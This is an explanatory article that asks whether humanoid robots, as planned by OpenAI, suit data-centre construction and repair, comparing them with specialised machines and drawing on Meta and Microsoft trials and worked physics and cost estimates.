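OpenAI expects its robots to work on infrastructure before they work in homes. It most needs data centres, which house the computers that train and run its models, so it would be one of its own first customers. Altman's argument for the human shape depends on the world already being designed for people, but a company that constructs its own buildings can design them for robots of other shapes.

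### Altman's plans for infrastructure

Altman linked humanoids to data centres more than a year before he announced a humanoid. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagined people making "the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He presented this scenario as conditional and gave no reason for the human shape. Dayanand's *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres* reports that he also spoke about self-replicating data centres at Gitex Global, a technology fair in Dubai.

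Whether such a population of robots grows depends on how much each one adds to production. If each robot does enough work to make *r* new robots a year and lasts *L* years, the number of robots *N* changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − 1/*L*) *N*

If a robot lasts four years, it has to contribute a quarter of a new robot each year to keep the number steady. If it contributes half a robot a year, the number doubles every 2.8 years. A machine that digs or welds faster raises *r* whatever its shape, and Altman's examples include jobs that machines of other shapes already do. Mining companies run driverless lorries, and chip factories carry silicon wafers between machines on overhead rails. It is unclear how soon AI could run a whole supply chain. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR thinks AI that needs no human help is nearly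 imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

Altman's near-term plans are more modest. The robots in his post of 31 May 2026 help skilled workers rather than replace them. On the Sources podcast, after answering "Both" to Heath's question, he gave data-centre robots as an example of robots with *different* shapes, according to IT之家's translation. He also said he hoped to use robots to build and maintain data centres. If the translation is right, his own example suggests that the first job he has in mind may not need a humanoid. OpenAI hasn't said what its humanoid will do first, according to Humanoid.guide.

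Altman went further on 29 October 2026, on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists robotics as a way to scale up "future gigawatt data centers". A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that he called self-replicating data centres "within grasp". Altman described AI-controlled robots that would run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build the data centres.

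Collison asked whether permits and parts were holding up data centres more than labour. It is a good question, because robots on the building site can speed up only the share of a project that waits for workers. If that share is *s*, and robots do the work *k* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at 30% and *k* at 2, the project goes about 18% faster. Even infinitely fast robots would speed it up by only 43%. Elon Musk told Collison on Cheeky Pint that turbine vanes and blades are the bottleneck for gas power plants, because casting them is very specialised. A humanoid could load a casting furnace but couldn't make the metal cool faster.

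Altman replied that robots could also make more of the scarce parts, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". That is plausible, but the work would then be done in factories, where specialised machines do best, rather than on the building site.

### Building a data centre

A building site is a better place for a general robot than a finished data centre, because the work and the ground change every week. Early on, the site has trenches, mud and unfinished stairs. Later, most of it is a large, flat concrete floor.

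Much of the electrical work is pulling cable. The force needed to drag a cable through a straight pipe is *T* = *μwL*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *w* is the cable's weight per metre and *L* is the length. Each bend multiplies the force by e^(*μθ*), where *θ* is the angle of the bend in radians. If three thick copper power cables together weigh 7.5 kilograms a metre and *μ* is 0.4, pulling them through 50 metres of straight pipe takes about 1,500 newtons. Two right-angled bends at the far end raise that to about 5,200 newtons. A humanoid of average weight, 66 kilograms, starts to slide when it pulls with about 390 newtons if its feet have a friction coefficient of 0.6.

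Electricians can't pull that hard either, so they anchor a winch to pull the cable. They thread the first rope, feed the cable in without kinks and connect the ends. Those jobs need arms and some dexterity, and only occasionally legs. Workers lay light network cable by hand, though, in trays above the racks (the tall frames that hold the servers). Two arms on a small lifting platform would suit that job.

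Pipe fitting also requires both strength and careful alignment. Many new data centres cool their processors with liquid, and a 6-metre length of 8-inch steel pipe weighs about 255 kilograms empty. A hoist has to hold it while somebody lines up the ends and tightens the bolts. For welded joints, contractors can clamp on a machine that moves the welding head in a full circle around the pipe, which no human arm can do. They can also weld large sections in a workshop and deliver them finished, which leaves less work to do on site. A humanoid might be useful for the last few joints in awkward corners, but it would need a hoist, just as a person does.

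Heavy machines have an even clearer advantage in lifting and carrying. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes motorised carts that Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested on loaded racks of up to 1,500 kilograms. Pushing a rack that heavy across a smooth floor takes about 300 newtons if rolling resistance is 2% of the weight. A 66-kilogram humanoid might just manage this, but pushing that hard at a height of 1 metre would shift its centre of pressure by 45 centimetres, so it would have to lean hard into the rack. On a 1:12 ramp the push needed rises to 1,500 newtons, about four times what the robot could exert before its feet slipped.

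The case for legs is stronger on ladders, scaffolding and rough ground. A legged robot could step over a trench or a bundle of pipes, and climb stairs before the building's lift is working. But builders often use scissor lifts instead of ladders, and a wheeled robot can drive onto a scissor lift. Construction companies already use Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot that is harder to topple than a biped, for inspections on rough ground.

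Most construction robots in use do one job from a vehicle. Hilti's Jaibot drives across a floor and drills holes in the ceiling, using a digital plan of the building to locate them. Schindler's R.I.S.E. hangs from a winch in a lift shaft, drills the walls and sets the anchor bolts, replacing dangerous work at height. Built Robotics drives the piles for solar farms with modified excavators. Maximo, developed by the power company AES, uses an arm on a vehicle to lift solar panels into place, and AES said in 2024 that it could halve the installation time. None of these machines has a human shape, but if their makers' claims are right, they can do part of the construction work Altman wants robots to do.

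### Replacing a cable or a server

A link in a finished data centre can fail because of a faulty transceiver, a finger-sized plug that converts electrical signals to light and back. Monitoring software can usually identify the port it is in, so the robot would not have to search for it.

A robot can nearly always reach that address on wheels. Staff once rolled a rack weighing more than a tonne along the same route, so a fairly large wheeled robot should fit too. The robot also has to reach the top slot, which in a rack with 48 slots of 44.45 millimetres is about 2.2 metres above the floor, allowing for the base. A person 163 centimetres tall, the average height of a humanoid, can reach only about 2 metres, so a humanoid of that height would need a stepladder. A wheeled robot could raise its arms on a lifting column.

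Next the robot has to get past the other cables. *CRAFT*, the page of Microsoft's data-centre robotics team, describes a tool inspired by chopsticks that slides between cables and opens a small gap around the port. The tool doesn't grip the cables, because a robot has trouble isolating one and might tangle them. The team tested the method in simulation and on two industrial arms, one holding the cables aside while the other inserted the transceiver. The method evidently benefits from a second arm but doesn't require fingers.

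The gap matters because the robot can do more damage than it repairs. If it works past 50 cables and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disturbing each, about one repair in 20 will cause a new fault. To reduce this risk, Microsoft built a gripper that holds a single transceiver and barely touches the cables beside it. A human-sized hand would be a poor fit, and technicians struggle with the same problem.

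Putting in the new part is harder than pulling out the old one, because the plug has to fit its port very closely. Microsoft uses admittance control, in which the robot measures the contact force and moves in response. In its simplest form, the speed at which the tool backs away is

*v* = (*F* − *F*₀) / *D*

where *F* is the measured force, *F*₀ is the intended force and *D* sets how strongly the robot reacts. If the intended force is 5 newtons, the measured force is 15, and *D* is 1,000 newton-seconds per metre, the tool retreats at 1 centimetre per second. This stops the robot from crushing the connector while it feels for the opening.

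Robots commonly search by sliding the plug lightly over the surface in a spiral. If the camera's estimate is off by up to *R* and the turns of the spiral are *p* apart, the longest path is about π*R*²/*p*. With an error of 2 millimetres and turns a quarter of a millimetre apart, that path is about 50 millimetres long and takes ten seconds at 5 millimetres per second. Doubling the camera error makes the search four times as long. Better vision therefore saves more time than a better hand, which supports Altman's view of the brain.

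Microsoft's robots used force sensing and purpose-built tools to remove and replace every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system, one of the most demanding kinds of AI hardware. Microsoft says the insertions had a high success rate but gives no number. The result is still the best evidence that robots can do this work.

Optical connectors are also difficult because the glass core that carries the light can be just 9 micrometres wide, and a speck of dust can block it. Technicians inspect and clean the connector's end before plugging it in. A specialised tool could hold a camera and a cleaner beside the gripper. A humanoid could use the technician's pen-shaped cleaner, but would have to find it, hold it straight and put it down afterwards.

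The last step, checking the repair, takes almost no physical work. To show with 95% confidence that a link makes fewer than one error in 10¹² bits, software has to send about 3 × 10¹² bits without an error. At 400 gigabits per second, that takes 7.5 seconds.

Replacing a whole server involves the same steps, but the load is much heavier. An Nvidia DGX H100, which holds eight AI processors, weighs about 130 kilograms, so technicians support it with a wheeled lift as it slides out. A robot built around such a lift, with two light arms for the cables and latches, seems the natural design. A humanoid could operate the technicians' lift as a separate machine, but that would add another task it could get wrong.

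### What operators have tried

Meta has tested the widest range of robots. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on interviews by WIRED, reports trials at Meta's sites in Altoona, Iowa, and New Albany, Ohio. tbreak reports that Meta also already uses a self-driving tugger and a wheeled inventory machine at several sites.

| Operator | Robot | Job | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
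| Meta | Self-driving tugger | Moving heavy racks | In use |
| Meta | Wheeled inventory machine | Tracking equipment | In use; on trial for finding faults |
| Meta | Two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables | On trial since June 2025 |
| Meta | Single Kinova arm | Switching servers off and on | On trial |
| Meta | ABB machines | Reseating components | On trial |
| Microsoft | Two industrial arms | Parting cables and inserting transceivers | Demonstrated |

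The robots that have progressed furthest do the simplest work. Meta's two Watney robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. One worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles, which suggests those roles are very repetitive. Helen Oleynikova, head of Exclaim Robotics, said there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

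Meta has also acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's success with a GB200 switch, because replacing the connectors on one switch is a much smaller job than wiring a whole system, and a robot in a demonstration doesn't have to work as fast as a technician.

Some of the failures have little to do with arms or hands. Meta's inventory machines have trouble with corners and with cables in their way, and workers have to move some machines between buildings. Legs might help with the cables. The machines' cameras are greyscale, so they can't distinguish a red warning light from a green one. A colour camera would solve that, but so would reading the equipment's status over the network, which is more direct because the lights are meant for people.

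Humanoids have barely entered data centres. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reports that the American company Hyperscale Data planned to put them in its Michigan data centre. Its subsidiary, Omnipresent Robotics, was due to start producing the first 30 robots in the third quarter of 2026. Because Hyperscale Data owns both the data centre and the robot maker, its plan is weak evidence that an independent operator would choose a humanoid.

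### Designing the building for the robot

OpenAI is learning to build its own data centres, so it could design them to avoid many of the problems that a humanoid is supposed to solve. It could keep cables away from the parts that fail most often, mark every port so that a camera can find it, and leave room above the aisle for a robot arm on a rail. The most useful change would probably be to use blind-mate connectors, which have guides that line up the two halves as a server slides in, so nobody has to plug them in by hand. Nvidia's GB200 racks already use these for power, cooling liquid and the links between processors, although technicians still attach other network cables at the front.

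Such changes are cheap compared with the equipment they serve. Press reports put the price of a full GB200 rack at about $3 million, so spending an extra $3,000 per rack on features for robots would add 0.1%. A new building can include these features from the start, which reduces *R* to a small addition to the design in the cost comparison between humanoids and specialised machines.

Microsoft took this approach furthest with Project Silica, which stores data in pieces of glass. Its engineers developed the storage medium, the shelves and the robots together. In the resulting library, small robots carry the glass between the machines that write, store and read it, so the shelves don't have to be within a person's reach.

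Data centres in orbit are the extreme case, since nobody has built anything there for a technician to walk through. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends dedicated machines and supervised robots for standard work on cartridges, power and cooling. It calls for standardised connectors that can survive many uses, and for robots that can recover other robots. For each megawatt of computing, it sets aside 3 to 7.5 tonnes of hardware to make repairs possible. That hardware would be expensive to launch, yet the design still doesn't rely on a general robot to cope with awkward parts.

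The same paper allows for 323 to 349 standard replacements a year for a one-megawatt cluster, or nearly one a day. Conditions on the ground are different, but at the same rate per megawatt, a gigawatt site would need about 900 a day. At 20 minutes each, that would occupy 15 robots for 20 hours a day. With so much repetition, a specialised machine would pay for itself quickly.

An owner can also design a data centre to run without repairs. Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder, put it on the seabed off Orkney in 2018 and left it for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land, and nobody replaced the ones that failed. Going without repairs suits cheap servers better than racks full of AI processors, where each failure takes expensive equipment out of use.

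### What a humanoid could add

Altman's argument for the humanoid form best fits data centres that already exist, and most of those running in 2030 will not be ones OpenAI designs from scratch. Existing sites have racks from several suppliers, with latches and cable routes that differ from row to row, and their owners can't switch everything off to rebuild. Meta's trials are hard partly because the robots have to work around equipment installed for human workers.

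AI hardware also changes almost every year. A machine that fits one generation of trays may not fit the next, while a general-purpose robot might need only new software and a different tool. Suppose a specialised machine costs $200,000 and does 20,000 replacements a year. Its purchase price adds $1.25 to the cost of each replacement if the machine lasts eight years, but $5 if a new rack design makes it obsolete after two. This favours a humanoid only if it can learn the new hardware quickly, and a pair of arms on a wheeled base could learn it just as well.

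A better reason to keep the robots close to human size is that they would work alongside people. The workers Altman's robots would support already have carts, lifts, hand tools and a routine for sharing jobs. A robot that can take the other end of a cable or hold a pipe steady fits into that routine, and when it gets stuck, a technician can take over with the same tools. Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers each year, so these robots would probably have plenty to do. But a humanoid that fell in an aisle could easily hit a technician or a $3 million rack.

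The strongest case for a humanoid in a data centre is unplanned repairs. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance could avoid 30 to 40% of system timeouts due to hardware failures, which would still leave most of them. Fixing a leaking coolant pipe behind a panel may require someone to move a cabinet, hold a torch, shut a valve and mop the floor. A capable humanoid could at least attempt all of these tasks, whereas an owner won't buy a specialised machine for a leak that happens twice a year.

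Legs would also be useful for some of that work. Cooling equipment often stands on the roof, at the top of a steep metal staircase. In older data centres, cables and cold air run under a raised floor, and lifting one tile leaves a hole about 60 centimetres square. A person can step over it, but a wheeled robot with a wide base has to go round or wait for someone to put the tile back.
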